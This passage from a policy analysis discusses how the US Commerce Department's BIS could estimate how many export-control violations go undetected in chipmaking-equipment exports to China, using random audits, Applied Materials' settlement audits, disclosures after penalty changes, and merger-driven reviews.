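Random audits would be the most direct test of how common violations are, which BIS can't learn from checks chosen by risk. If BIS picked 100 suppliers at random from those that export to Chinese chip factories and found no violations, the share of violators would probably be below 3 per cent. If the share were 3 per cent, an audit that caught every violation would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. If the audit found ten violators, weak detection would be the better explanation for the small number of known cases.

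BIS could begin random audits without new powers, because the EAR already require exporters to keep records for five years and produce them on request. But auditors would have to include small parts suppliers and check whether each company had interpreted the rules correctly. Audits of American exporters would still miss used machines that are resold in China.

Applied Materials' settlement will provide a narrower test. The company must audit its compliance for all chipmaking equipment covered by the EAR that it sends to or within China. Its report on 2026 is due by July 2027 and its report on 2027 a year later, according to BIS. A clean result would support the view that the company mostly complies, though a company under this much scrutiny is likely to be more careful than usual. BIS is also unlikely to publish the reports.

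Changes in penalties and awards offer another way to test how much goes unreported. If many companies know of violations they have not reported, a higher risk of punishment should lead some of them to disclose. Total civil and criminal penalties in BIS's cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, so a rise in disclosures in 2026 would suggest that companies had been leaving known violations unreported. An award programme like the one in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would allow a similar test using tips.

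The useful figure would be the number of reports about conduct from before the change. An increase would mean that companies or employees had been holding back, whereas an increase in reports about recent conduct could simply mean that BIS had introduced more rules. If the number stayed flat, there might be nothing to report, or companies might still expect to escape detection. Outsiders could run this test only if BIS published disclosures by the date of the conduct.

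Mergers could provide a rough equivalent of the Arthur Andersen experiment. A company that buys a parts supplier often reviews the supplier's past exports, because it may inherit liability for any violations. If newly acquired suppliers disclosed violations three times as often as similar independent ones, that would suggest most violations at independent suppliers stay hidden. Buyers may avoid companies with obvious compliance problems, so this comparison could understate the share that stays hidden.
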